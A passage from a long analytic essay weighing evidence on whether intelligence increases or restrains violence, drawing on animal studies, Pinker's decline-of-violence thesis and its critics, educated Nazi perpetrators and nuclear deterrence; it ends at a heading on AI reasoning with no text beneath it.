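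Most worker ants never reproduce, so one that dies defending the nest loses no offspring and protects a queen who is usually her mother. Natural selection can therefore favour workers that fight to the death, even though none of them could plan a battle. Organised violence does not require intelligent individuals, but intelligence might still make violence more common. Biologists can look for this effect by comparing species.

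### Killing among mammals

*The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) covers more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. For each species, the researchers calculated the percentage of deaths caused by members of the same species, whether through infanticide, cannibalism or fights. They found such killings in almost 40 per cent of the species, but the average across all species was only 0.3 per cent of deaths.

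Closely related species tended to have similar rates of lethal violence. On a scale from 0 (relatives are no more alike than unrelated species) to 1 (relatives are as alike as random change along the family tree would make them), these rates scored about 0.6. Gómez and colleagues could therefore use our relatives alone to predict that other people would cause 2 per cent of human deaths. That is close to their estimates for the earliest primates (2.3 per cent) and the common ancestor of the apes (1.8 per cent), and remains from prehistoric bands and tribes suggest a similar rate.

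This is some evidence against the generator view. The human brain had tripled in size by then, so if intelligence made our ancestors much more murderous, prehistoric people should have killed each other far more often than we would expect from the rates in related species. But rates varied widely between prehistoric groups, and many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. Intelligence could also have both made killing easier and restrained it, with little effect on the overall rate.

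The most violent species, the meerkat, was not especially brainy. *The evolutionary level of human violence* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) reports that more than 19 per cent of meerkats are killed by other meerkats. Many of the victims are pups, since dominant females routinely kill the young of subordinate ones, according to *Do Animals Murder Each Other?* (Live Science). In *The Nature of Human Violence* (Pacific Standard), Gómez also mentions high rates in rhinos, marmots and horses. Killing seems to be rare among bats, which have tiny brains, and whales, which have some of the largest brains of any animal, although deaths at sea are easy to miss.

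### Has anyone tested brain size?

Gómez and colleagues tested two traits and found higher rates of killing in species that live in groups and in species that defend territories. Animals that live together have more opportunities to kill each other, and a territory gives them something to fight over. Gómez and colleagues did not test whether brain size predicts killing.

A later study, *Killing conspecific adults in mammals* (Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías, 2021), left out the killing of infants. It tested seven traits, but brain size was again not one of them. Males were more likely to kill adults in species where they are larger than females or have weapons such as antlers. Females were more likely to do so in species where adults kill infants, probably because mothers fight to protect their young.

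Most killings by males seem to be accidents, as when two stags fight over mates and one dies of his wounds. Researchers recorded adult killings in 352 species, but deliberate ones in only 47. Of these, 24 were rodents, 13 were primates and 10 were carnivores, so deliberate killing is not confined to the most intelligent mammals. Rodents may be the largest group partly because they have more species than any other order of mammals.

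The closest thing to a test of whether larger-brained animals are more violent is a study of everyday conflict between female primates. Cowl and Shultz (2017) compared 45 populations from 23 species in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*. Females in species with larger brains had more conflicts per hour, even after the researchers accounted for group size.

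However, primates with larger brains did not have significantly more conflict between each pair of females. For example, a female who has two conflicts an hour among twenty companions has twice as many conflicts as a female who has one among five, but half as many with each companion (0.1 an hour rather than 0.2). Cowl and Shultz suggest that primates evolved larger brains to cope with competition, in which case conflict would be a cause of intelligence rather than a result. They also counted submission and stepping aside for a rival as conflict, so their findings are weak evidence about violence and no evidence about killing.

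### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest living relatives and have similarly sized brains and broadly similar abilities. Wilson and colleagues (2014) collected five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities. They counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees, about eight per community, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Chimpanzees did not kill more often where people had disturbed them more.

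The difference is too large for general intelligence to explain. But bonobos are not gentle in every way. Mouginot and colleagues (2024) found that male bonobos were aggressive towards other males more often than male chimpanzees were. Bonobos almost always acted alone, whereas chimpanzees more often attacked in groups. Chimpanzees kill more often, so which species seems more aggressive depends on whether we count incidents or deaths.

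Frequent squabbling and killing seem to be largely unrelated in other primates too. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) compared five kinds of aggression in 100 primate species and subspecies, including humans. Species with more threats, chases and minor bites were not clearly more or less likely to kill. But species that killed adults from other groups were also more likely to kill adults in their own (a correlation of about 0.5). This supports Wrangham's doubt that war between groups made our ancestors more peaceful within their own groups.

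Majolo and colleagues did not test brain size either. They also lacked data on how often each species kills, so they recorded only whether it had ever happened. A species with one known killing counted the same as chimpanzees, which have dozens.

### The split at Ngogo

For two decades, the largest known community of wild chimpanzees lived together at Ngogo in Uganda. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the community began to separate into two groups in 2015 and had split permanently by 2018. The Western group then repeatedly attacked the Central group. The University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026) reports at least 24 deaths, including those of seven adult males.

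The victims had lived, fed and groomed with their attackers for years. Greater intelligence cannot explain why these chimpanzees started killing each other, because they did not become more intelligent in 2015. Their relationships had changed. The cause of the split is unknown, but one possibility is that several chimpanzees with friends in both groups died for reasons unrelated to the conflict, leaving the survivors with fewer friends on the other side.

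Something similar happened at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s. According to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, males from one faction killed all six males and one female from the other over four years. Some primatologists doubted that the split was natural because researchers had often given the chimpanzees bananas, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*. The Ngogo case makes it much harder to attribute such splits to feeding by researchers.

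### What planning adds

The Western group was smaller at first. ASU News' *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026) reports that it was more cohesive, started most of the attacks, and eventually overcame its disadvantage in numbers and pushed the Central group out of much of the land they had shared. A small community can do this if its members travel together and catch rivals separated from their group, because ten males on patrol outnumber two males from a larger community whose other members are feeding elsewhere.

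Chimpanzees on patrol travel along or beyond the edge of their territory. The Ngogo chimpanzees had patrolled together for years, but as they split they began to patrol against each other. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) dates these patrols from 2016 and says that Western chimpanzees carried out most of them, increasingly often over the following years. Many of the patrols came before deadly attacks. Wolves and African wild dogs sometimes kill members of other groups when they meet them, but chimpanzees also enter a neighbour's territory and attack vulnerable animals there.

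Killing a healthy adult is dangerous, but less so when the attackers outnumber the victim. Suppose a serious injury reduces a male's future reproduction by 100 units, and removing a rival adds 16 units, shared equally among the attackers. A male who attacks alone with a 30 per cent risk of serious injury gains 16 units but loses 30 on average, so he does better to leave the rival alone. If eight males attack together and each has a 1 per cent risk, each gains 2 units and loses only 1 on average. In the killings that Wilson and colleagues studied, the attackers typically outnumbered the victims by eight to one.

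Chimpanzees have also used greater numbers against gorillas, a much stronger species. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two attacks in Gabon in which chimpanzees greatly outnumbered a group of gorillas. The victim was an infant gorilla both times.

An animal that can judge its odds of winning might start fewer fights. If a male meets strangers ten times and his party has a clear advantage in five of those encounters, he starts ten fights if he always attacks, but only five if he waits for an advantage. Waiting lets him avoid the fights most likely to injure him while killing about as many rivals. Intelligence would then reduce the number of fights but increase the share that end in a death.

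It is less clear how much intelligence any of this requires. Majolo and colleagues argue that killing adults is easier for animals that can cooperate, plan an ambush and bring enough attackers. But they think most other primates, except possibly chimpanzees, kill adults without a plan, for instance when one animal gets cut off from its group during a clash. *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* (2014) compared 86 groups from 38 species and found no evolutionary link between cognitive ability and how often males formed coalitions. Males may be able to gang up on a rival by following a simple rule, such as joining a friend who is already fighting.

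### A reason to kill, or only the skill?

Patrols and ambushes show that chimpanzees are good at killing, but they don't explain why chimpanzees kill. They may kill because they understand what they stand to gain, as the weak generator view would predict. Or evolution may have given males an urge to attack outnumbered strangers, and intelligence helps them satisfy it, which fits the amplifier view.

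Killing does seem to bring benefits. Wood and colleagues (2025) studied the Ngogo community before it split, when it had killed many of its neighbours and taken some of their land. Females had more than twice as many babies in the three years after the expansion as in the three years before, and more of the infants survived. More food and fewer hostile neighbours could explain both changes, but comparing one community before and after a single event cannot rule out other causes.

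We can't infer what the attackers wanted from such benefits. Animals mate without knowing that it leads to offspring, and a chimpanzee could attack a stranger without knowing that his community will have more fruit next year. Natural selection would spread the urge to attack as long as attacking helped the attackers reproduce on average. Researchers could test for foresight by checking whether chimpanzees stop attacking when there is no land or food to gain. If they kept attacking at a real risk to themselves, that would suggest they act on an urge rather than foresight.

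Bonobos are probably intelligent enough to carry out a raid, but they seem to lack the motive or the opportunity. Wrangham notes that female bonobos band together against aggressive males, so violence may be riskier for a male bonobo than for a male chimpanzee. Researchers cannot easily tell whether male bonobos kill less because of this risk or because they want different things. Chimpanzees and bonobos have roughly the same I in the equation but differ in other ways, so comparing them shows that intelligence alone does not determine how much a species kills. The comparison does not show whether b or c is zero.

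### Why species are hard to compare

Closely related species are not independent pieces of evidence. If ten monkey species inherited both large brains and a tendency to kill from one ancestor, the two traits may have evolved together only once, but a simple correlation would count ten separate cases. Gómez, Majolo, Cowl and their colleagues all used statistical methods that account for shared ancestry, but even with these methods, the evidence is limited by how many times the traits evolved independently.

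There are also few highly intelligent species to compare, so the result can depend on one or two of them. Among the great apes, for example, chimpanzees are more violent than bonobos. Brain size, moreover, is only a rough guide to intelligence. Powell and Barton note in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* that recent studies disagree about whether social life or ecology matters more to primate brain size.

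Intelligent animals could seem more violent only because scientists have watched them for longer. Suppose the adults in a typical group kill one of their own once every 20 years on average. Researchers who watch a group for two years have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a killing, while those who watch for 30 years have about a 78 per cent chance. Scientists have watched chimpanzees for decades, partly because they are intelligent and closely related to us, and new cases still turn up. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* (Drummond-Clarke, Fryns and colleagues, 2023) reports one from the Issa Valley in Tanzania.

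In the full sample of the 2021 study of adult killings, about 25 per cent of species had a recorded killing. The figure rose to 64 per cent when Gómez and colleagues removed species with no known killings and too little relevant research. The true share is probably in between, since removing only species without known killings pushes the figure up. Even the smaller samples may contain mistakes, because Majolo and colleagues found that seven primate species were listed as non-killers although other researchers had seen them kill adults.

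Comparing individuals of the same species would avoid many of these problems. Researchers could test the memory and planning of wild chimpanzees, then record which ones lead patrols, join attacks or stay behind. They would still have to account for age, rank and strength, since a clever male might join more attacks only because he has more allies.

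## Have better-educated societies and leaders been less violent?

Comparing species cannot separate intelligence from everything else that differs between them, but human history allows a comparison within one species. Average scores on intelligence tests have risen too much within a few generations for evolution to be the cause. If intelligence restrains violence, violence should have fallen as scores rose, and Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it did.

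### The escalator of reason

Pinker gives several causes for the decline of violence, including stronger governments and wider sympathy, but he thinks reason may be the most important psychological one over the long term. He calls it the escalator of reason, a metaphor he takes from the philosopher Peter Singer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want to stay alive and unhurt.
2. They live among others who can hurt them and who can follow an argument.
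3. Someone who wants others not to hurt him has to give them a reason, and "because I am me" persuades nobody. He has to appeal to a rule that also forbids him to hurt them.
4. As people get better at abstract thinking, they apply the rule to more people, including foreigners and other races.
5. They also notice that feuds and wars leave both sides worse off, and start to treat violence as a problem to solve.
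6. Knowledge removes false beliefs that had justified killing, such as the belief that Jews poison wells.

Pinker accepts Hume's point that reasoning can serve war as well as peace, depending on what the reasoner wants. The first two steps are meant to answer this by supplying an ordinary desire and a social setting in which reasoning favours peace. But the third step applies only to someone who needs to persuade others. A king whose army nobody can resist may agree that pain is bad for his subjects in the same way it is for him, and still hurt them. The argument therefore predicts restraint among people of roughly equal power, but is little help in predicting how someone strong enough to ignore the others will behave.

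Pinker cites the Flynn effect as evidence that people have become better at abstract thinking. In the early 1980s the philosopher James Flynn noticed that publishers of IQ tests kept resetting the scores, because each generation answered more questions correctly than the last. An average teenager of 2011 would have had an IQ of 130 by the standards of 1910, 30 points above the average at the time.

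A score of 70 is close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, and most people in 1910 were obviously not disabled. The gains are much larger on questions about similarities and analogies than on vocabulary or arithmetic. A modern child asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common says that both are mammals. Flynn thought that someone in 1900 would have been more likely to say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true but earns no marks. Schooling seems to have taught people to sort things into abstract categories, so the Flynn effect is better evidence of a change in mental habits than of a general rise in the ability to get things done.

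Pinker's fourth step depends on that habit. Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* argues that people who learned to class dogs and rabbits together also got better at seeing people of different races as members of one group. Pinker calls this a moral Flynn effect, though he claims only that the idea "is not crazy". Thinking in abstract categories can also spread hatred, as with the father in the earlier example, who came to hate factory owners he had never met.

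According to Econlib (2015), Pinker says his "escalator of reason" predicts only that intelligence is linked to classical liberalism, which puts the freedom and well-being of individuals above the demands of tribe and tradition. Classical liberals have opposed slavery and torture, but they have also supported wars to free people from tyrants.

### Do the dates match?

Pinker's clearest figures are for homicide, which fell in western Europe from about 40 killings per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. Some of this decline is due to better medicine, since surgeons now save many people who would once have died of their wounds, but medicine alone can't explain a thirtyfold fall.

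Most of the fall in European homicide came too early for the Flynn effect to explain. The criminologist Manuel Eisner, whose estimates Pinker uses, put the rate at about 11 per 100,000 people a year in the seventeenth century and 3 in the eighteenth. Measured IQ gains came mainly in the twentieth century, when the rate was already low. Abstract reasoning may have improved earlier, as more people learned to read, but there are no test scores from that period to confirm it. In the United States, the homicide rate roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980, while test scores continued to rise.

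The same centuries also brought police, courts and greater wealth. A government that hangs murderers and settles land disputes gives people of any intelligence a reason to avoid violence. Pinker points out that better-educated countries have fewer civil wars, even after accounting for some other differences between them. But civil war closes schools and drives teachers abroad, so some of this link may come from war reducing education.

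His figures for war are more controversial. He estimates that about 15 per cent of people in stateless societies died violently, five times the share killed by war, genocide and man-made famine in the twentieth century. The prehistoric remains that Gómez and colleagues studied suggest a rate closer to 2 per cent, so the size of this early fall depends heavily on which societies researchers count.

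Pinker also ranks history's worst atrocities by the share of the world's population they killed. On that measure the Second World War, with 55 million dead, barely makes the top ten, far behind the Mongol conquests. *A review of The Better Angels of Our Nature*, in the Claremont Review of Books, objects that he counts twentieth-century wars separately, which makes each look smaller. Historians also tend to group older wars under one name. The Mongol conquests lasted for generations, and treating them as one event makes the past look worse.

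### Is war becoming rarer or less deadly?

*Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations are Less Warlike* (Kordunsky, 2013) reports the death rates Pinker relies on. War killed about 70 people per 100,000 a year in nineteenth-century France, 60 in the first half of the twentieth century, and 0.3 in the early twenty-first. The first figure covers only France, which fought a great deal, so the fall from 60 to 0.3 is the more useful comparison.

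The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected that almost anything states do will seem to decline when divided by such a fast-growing population. A war that kills a million people kills 100 per 100,000 in a world of one billion and 14 per 100,000 in a world of seven billion. Larger countries also tend to put a smaller share of their people into the army. The average person's risk is lower in the larger world, which matters, but governments may be just as willing to fight.

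To measure states' willingness to fight, Braumoeller counted how often they threatened, displayed or used force against each other from 1816 onwards, and adjusted for their opportunities to do so. Uruguay, for example, can realistically fight only Argentina or Brazil, whereas the United States can fight almost anyone. The adjustment matters because there are now many more countries. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs and 190 form 17,955, so if the number of wars doubled while the number of states grew from 50 to 190, wars per pair would still fall by about 86 per cent. But most of the new pairs are like Uruguay and Iran, which have neither the means nor a reason to fight. After allowing for this, Braumoeller found that the willingness to fight had gone up and down without a lasting trend.

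Pinker replied that this method gives a warning shot the same weight as a major war. He thought the American missile strike on Sudan in 1998 had been much less likely to escalate than the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He also asked why so many states would have cut conscription and military spending if they were as ready to fight as ever.

Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) measures how often conflicts start separately from how deadly they become. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that, leaving out the jumps during the world wars, the median rate at which conflicts began quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War. It then fell by more than half, to less than twice its 1815 level. Whether the rate appears to have declined therefore depends on the starting year, since it fell steeply after 1985 but may still be higher than in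 1815.

He found no clear decline in the deadliness of individual wars, even when he divided deaths by world population. According to Law & Liberty, the record is consistent with chance alone determining whether a war stays small or becomes very large. On this view, leaders who start a limited war cannot know that it will stay limited.

Other researchers do find a decline over a shorter period. In *The Waning of War is Real*, Lacina and Gleditsch (2013) defended their earlier finding that battle deaths had fallen since the Second World War. They argued that errors in the data could explain the fall only under very strong assumptions.

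### Why a long peace can be weak evidence

Suppose small wars kill 10,000 people every year, and each year there is also a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills 50 million. The average toll is 10,000 plus 1 per cent of 50 million, or 510,000 a year. But there is about an even chance that 70 years will pass without the larger war. A historian of those years would estimate the toll at 10,000 a year, about one fiftieth of the true average. If governments then prevented half of the small wars, deaths would appear to halve, although the true average would fall by only about 1 per cent.

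Suppose that education had halved the yearly chance of the enormous war, to 0.5 per cent. The chance of 70 years without such a war would then be about 70 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if the yearly chance had stayed at 1 per cent. The long peace is 1.4 times as likely in the safer world, so it is weak evidence that the world has become safer.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, argue that a few extreme wars can dominate the average death toll. They collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people, including some mass killings by dictators. A single event such as the Second World War, which they put at 73 million deaths, can outweigh hundreds of others. Among conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, the recorded average is about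 18 million deaths. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average is about 37 million, because the record is too short to include the worst wars that could happen.

In Cirillo and Taleb's data, wars that killed more than 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and large wars over the past five centuries seem to have occurred at random, with no trend. If a war that deadly is equally likely in any year, the chance of going 80 years without one is e^(−80/93), or about 42 per cent. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the peace since 1945 is too short to show that anything has changed. Their method justifies their statement that the data neither support nor contradict a change, but not their claim elsewhere that the results refute the idea of a more peaceful world.

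The historical figures are also poor. Cirillo and Taleb use an estimate of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, or about 390 million when scaled to the population of 2015. But the real number could be a tenth as large, since tax officials may have counted fewer people after the rebellion partly because there were fewer officials to do the counting. The general pattern still held when Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts.

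The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* describes a similar calculation by Braumoeller. Wars that engulf the whole international system have broken out about twice a century, which is a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of going 70 years without one is 24 per cent. It falls below 5 per cent, a common threshold for statistical significance, only after about 150 years.

Pinker gets a very different answer by counting all wars between great powers, which used to happen every few years. At the rate from 1495 to 1945, there should have been about nine such wars in 65 years, and he calculates that the chance of at most one was one in a thousand. A long gap is far more informative when the event used to be common than when it was always rare. If Braumoeller is right that any war can grow into an enormous one by chance, fewer wars between great powers should also mean fewer catastrophes,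 so Pinker's count is the better evidence for his view.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker said that his book described the past and that he had repeatedly acknowledged in it that a catastrophic war was possible. As evidence of the peace since 1945, he cited not only the number of quiet years but also the near disappearance of conquest, shorter military service, and the fact that rich countries no longer planned wars against each other. He argued that war could have become less likely even if the worst possible war had become deadlier. He also noted that homicide, torture and slavery do not follow the statistics of war, since nobody expects slave auctions to return suddenly. The economist Michael Spagat likewise thinks much of the book would hold up even if its claim about war did not.

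Some of Pinker's evidence looks weaker now. He cited a Russian invasion of Europe as an example of an event that had become less likely, but Russia has since invaded Ukraine. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, up from 187,000 the year before, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026).

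About 153,000 of those deaths were in battle, or roughly 1.9 per 100,000 people worldwide. That is six times the rate of 0.3 when Pinker was writing, but about a thirtieth of the rate in the first half of the twentieth century. The war in Ukraine accounted for 62 per cent of battle deaths. Killings of civilians by armed groups and governments rose by more than 400 per cent in a year, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. The world's schooling changed little between 2024 and 2025, so changes this large must come mainly from particular leaders and conflicts.

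Even a proven decline in war would not show that education caused it. Trade, alliances and nuclear weapons spread over the same decades, and Braumoeller thinks agreements between groups of states explain peace better than changes in people's minds. Some of the best-educated countries started the two world wars. In 1914 nearly all Germans could read, and Germany had many of the world's leading universities.

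### Are cleverer presidents more peaceful?

Pinker also looked for an effect of intelligence among leaders, who have far more influence over war than ordinary citizens. He used the estimates of US presidents' IQs in Dean Keith Simonton's *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership* (2006). Between 1946 and 2008, wars involving the United States tended to cause fewer battle deaths under presidents with higher estimated IQs. The correlation was −0.45, and each additional IQ point was associated with 13,440 fewer deaths.

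Simonton combined three older measures, since no president in that period took a test for the study. In the first, from 1926, the psychologist Catherine Cox estimated childhood IQs from biographies by comparing the ages at which people reached certain accomplishments with the ages at which most children do. A boy who did at 8 what most do at 12 would get an IQ of 150. Cox covered only eight presidents, all from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For the second measure, judges read descriptions of presidents with the names removed and rated each president on adjectives such as "wise" and "curious", which gave a score for intellectual brilliance. For the third, experts on each president rated his openness to experience, which includes imagination, a love of art and a readiness to question values.

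Because the three measures were correlated, Simonton could estimate missing values statistically, including the IQ of every president since Cox's time. The table gives his results for the eleven presidents in Pinker's comparison, using the highest of four IQ scales. An average president has a brilliance score of 0, and openness runs from 0 to 100.

| President | Brilliance | Openness | Estimated IQ |
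|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | 0.2 | 1.7 | 139.8 |
| Eisenhower | −0.7 | 29 | 145.1 |
| Kennedy | 1.8 | 82 | 159.8 |
| Johnson | −0.2 | 7 | 140.6 |
| Nixon | 0.4 | 14 | 142.9 |
| Ford | −0.6 | 8 | 140.4 |
| Carter | 0.0 | 77 | 156.8 |
| Reagan | 0.4 | 10 | 141.9 |
| G. H. W. Bush | −0.3 | 18 | 143.0 |
| Clinton | 1.0 | 82 | 159.0 |
| G. W. Bush | −0.7 | 0 | 138.5 |

Eight presidents have IQ estimates between 138 and 146, while Kennedy, Carter and Clinton have estimates close to 160. Pinker's correlation therefore mostly compares these three with the other eight. They are also the only three with high openness scores. Carter has a lower brilliance score than Truman, Nixon or Reagan, so his high IQ estimate comes from his openness score. If the pattern is real, it may mean that imaginative presidents who question conventional values fight less, rather than that intelligent presidents do.

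The correlation could also easily be due to chance. With eleven cases, a correlation of −0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.83 to +0.21, and unrelated data would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in six. Most of the deaths came in Korea and Vietnam, under Truman, Johnson and Nixon. If the three deadliest presidencies had been assigned at random among the eleven men, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that none went to Kennedy, Carter or Clinton.

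Counting deaths by presidency also attributes each war to whoever was in office at the time. Kennedy raised the number of American military advisers in Vietnam to about 16,000, but most of the deaths came under his successors. He also took part in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which came close to nuclear war but adds almost nothing to a count of battle deaths. If that crisis carried even a 1 per cent risk of a war that would have killed 100 million people, its expected death toll was one million.

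Simonton was mainly interested in how experts rate presidents. Brilliance had a correlation of 0.56 with those ratings, but highly rated presidents were not necessarily peaceful, and researchers have used years of war as a predictor of presidential greatness. Simonton calls the IQ figures tentative. Theodore Roosevelt has an above-average brilliance score of 0.9, yet Pinker quotes his remark that nine out of ten "good Indians" were dead ones to show how badly great men once reasoned about other races. Pinker can answer that moral progress depends on ideas a whole society shares. If so, a leader's own intelligence may matter less than the ideas he learned from his contemporaries.

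### Doctorates at Wannsee

On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met in a villa at Wannsee, in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates, mostly in law. This proves that education is not enough to prevent evil, though people often cite it as proof that education does nothing to prevent it. It is less clear that education contributed to the murders.

German units had already shot hundreds of thousands of Jews in the Soviet Union before the officials met at Wannsee, and the first gassings at the Chełmno camp had begun the month before, so the officials did not reason their way to the aim at the meeting. Reinhard Heydrich, who led it, was a former naval officer without a degree, and Adolf Eichmann, who drew up the minutes, had left school early. The lawyers' skills helped the state carry out the plan, because a bureaucracy that intends to deport people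 from a whole continent, unlike a mob, needs a legal definition of its victims. Wilhelm Stuckart, for example, had co-written a commentary on the Nazi race laws, and argued at Wannsee about how to treat people with both Jewish and non-Jewish grandparents.

The way officials were selected explains most of the doctorates, since senior posts in German ministries usually required legal training. If, say, 60 per cent of such officials had a doctorate, a random group of fifteen would include about nine on average. To find out whether education made officials more willing to take part, historians would have to compare those who took part with equally senior officials who refused, and very few refused.

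The Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that shot Jews and others behind the eastern front, also had educated leaders. Nine of the seventeen leaders in Einsatzgruppe A had doctorates, and Otto Rasch, who commanded another of the units, had two. These men were even more strongly selected, because the SS security service sought out young graduates who were also committed Nazis. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 leaders of the SS security headquarters and found that about two thirds had been to university.

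Universities may have helped to create the aim in some of these cases. The Nazi students' organisation took control of Germany's national student union in 1931, two years before Hitler came to power. German students could learn a theory of race that made murder seem like hygiene or self-defence. But they learned it from other people, much as students elsewhere learned to oppose slavery. Schooling had made them better able to follow abstract arguments, but it did not ensure that they chose good ones.

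Otto Ohlendorf, an economist who led Einsatzgruppe D, testified that it had killed about 90,000 people in his year as commander. When prosecutors asked why his men had shot children, he answered that the children of murdered parents would grow up to be a danger to Germany. This is the same kind of reasoning that leads a declining state to attack a growing one. He could use foresight to justify killing children who threatened nobody only because he had already accepted the killing of their parents. He may also have invented the argument afterwards to present killings motivated by hatred as strategic.

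The men who did the shooting were often much less educated. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a police battalion of about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and working-class, that shot at least 38,000 Jews in Poland and put another 45,000 on trains to the death camp at Treblinka. Their commander let them opt out of the first massacre, and only about a dozen did so at once. Both educated and less educated men took part in the killing, but a few educated men at the top could direct the violence of thousands.

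### The Nuremberg defendants

The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the 21 leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg and published the scores in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). They ranged from 106 to 143 and averaged 128, which is higher than about 97 per cent of people score. Hermann Göring, once Hitler's deputy, scored 138.

These men had run ministries, armed forces and a national bank, so their high scores are not surprising. Cabinet ministers in peaceful countries would probably score well too. Intelligence helped these men reach positions where they could do enormous harm, while a less intelligent man with Göring's ambitions might only have bullied people locally.

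The defendants' scores give no sign that intelligence made them crueller. Hjalmar Schacht, the former head of the central bank, scored highest and was acquitted. Julius Streicher, whose newspaper had promoted hatred of Jews for two decades, scored lowest. The three acquitted men averaged 136, compared with 127 for the other eighteen. This difference means little with so few cases, and clever defendants may also be better at arguing their innocence. Several of the most important perpetrators, including Hitler, Himmler and Heydrich, died before they could be tested.

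### Engineers among violent Islamists

For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog collected biographies of nearly 500 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Many had been to university, and about 45 per cent of the graduates whose subject they could identify had studied engineering, a much higher share than among students in the same countries.

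Gambetta and Hertog found little support for the idea that terrorist groups have many engineers because they need people who can build bombs. The groups recruited mainly through friends and people they trusted, and many of the engineers never worked on weapons. Efficiency therefore explains less here than it does at Wannsee.

They give more weight to frustrated ambition. In countries such as Egypt, engineering was a prestigious degree, but the economy failed to provide the careers graduates expected. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, they were not over-represented. This fits the idea that intelligent people turn to violence less when they have better alternatives. A talented man whose alternatives disappear loses that restraint, and he may also lose more than a less talented man would.

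Engineers are also unusually common among far-right extremists but very rare among left-wing ones, who more often studied the humanities or social sciences. Frustration does not explain this difference. Gambetta and Hertog suggest that personality does, because people who like order and clear answers and dislike ambiguity are drawn to both engineering and the far right. If intelligence were the cause, graduates in other demanding subjects such as physics should also be overrepresented, and left-wing groups should include more engineers.

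Nobody needs a degree to join a terrorist group, so selection works differently here than it did in Nazi Germany. But biographies usually survive only for leaders and well-known members, who are likely to be better educated than the rest. The engineers who joined are also very few compared with the millions of engineers in these countries who never attacked anyone.

### Weapons and the scale of harm

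On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed some 80,000 to 100,000 people. Five months later, a single bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, which killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of the year. In both attacks, the air force was trying to make Japan surrender. Its motive was no more hostile in the second, but physicists had given each plane several hundred times the power to kill. By 1954 the United States had tested a bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

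The physicist Leo Szilard, who had realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, pressed the American government to begin research because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first, not because he wanted to kill people. This fits the weak generator view quite well, since a less able scientist would not have foreseen the danger and would have had no reason to ask for such a weapon. In July 1945, with Germany defeated, Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had already left the project after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. The threat that had given both men a reason to build the weapon had gone, though their understanding of physics had not changed.

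Greater destructive power can also deter states from using it. In the earlier example of two states disputing a prize worth 100, war was worth 50 to A. Suppose B now has nuclear weapons, and any war carries a 5 per cent risk of retaliation in which A would lose 10,000. War is then worth 50 − 500 = −450 to A, so A would rather give up the whole prize. A is as greedy as before and needs only to understand the risk and care about its own survival, as Pinker's first step assumes.

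Whether this makes the world safer depends on how often deterrence fails. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be ten large wars a century, each killing a million people. With them there is one, which has a 10 per cent chance of turning nuclear and killing 500 million people, and otherwise kills a million. There are 90 per cent fewer wars, but the average death toll rises from 10 million a century to about 51 million. In this example, deterrence saves lives on average only if the chance of a war turning nuclear is below about 1.8 per cent.

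No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly on a large scale. But deterrence does not prevent all fighting between nuclear powers. Uppsala University lists India and Pakistan among the states in conflict in 2025. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia, whereas people now have the technology to kill everyone on earth.

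Deterrence also depends on the judgement of particular people. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a false alarm. He was right, and his reasoning may have helped to prevent a war. But the danger existed only because people of above-average intelligence had built the missiles on both sides.

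## What happens when an AI system's reasoning ability is increased?

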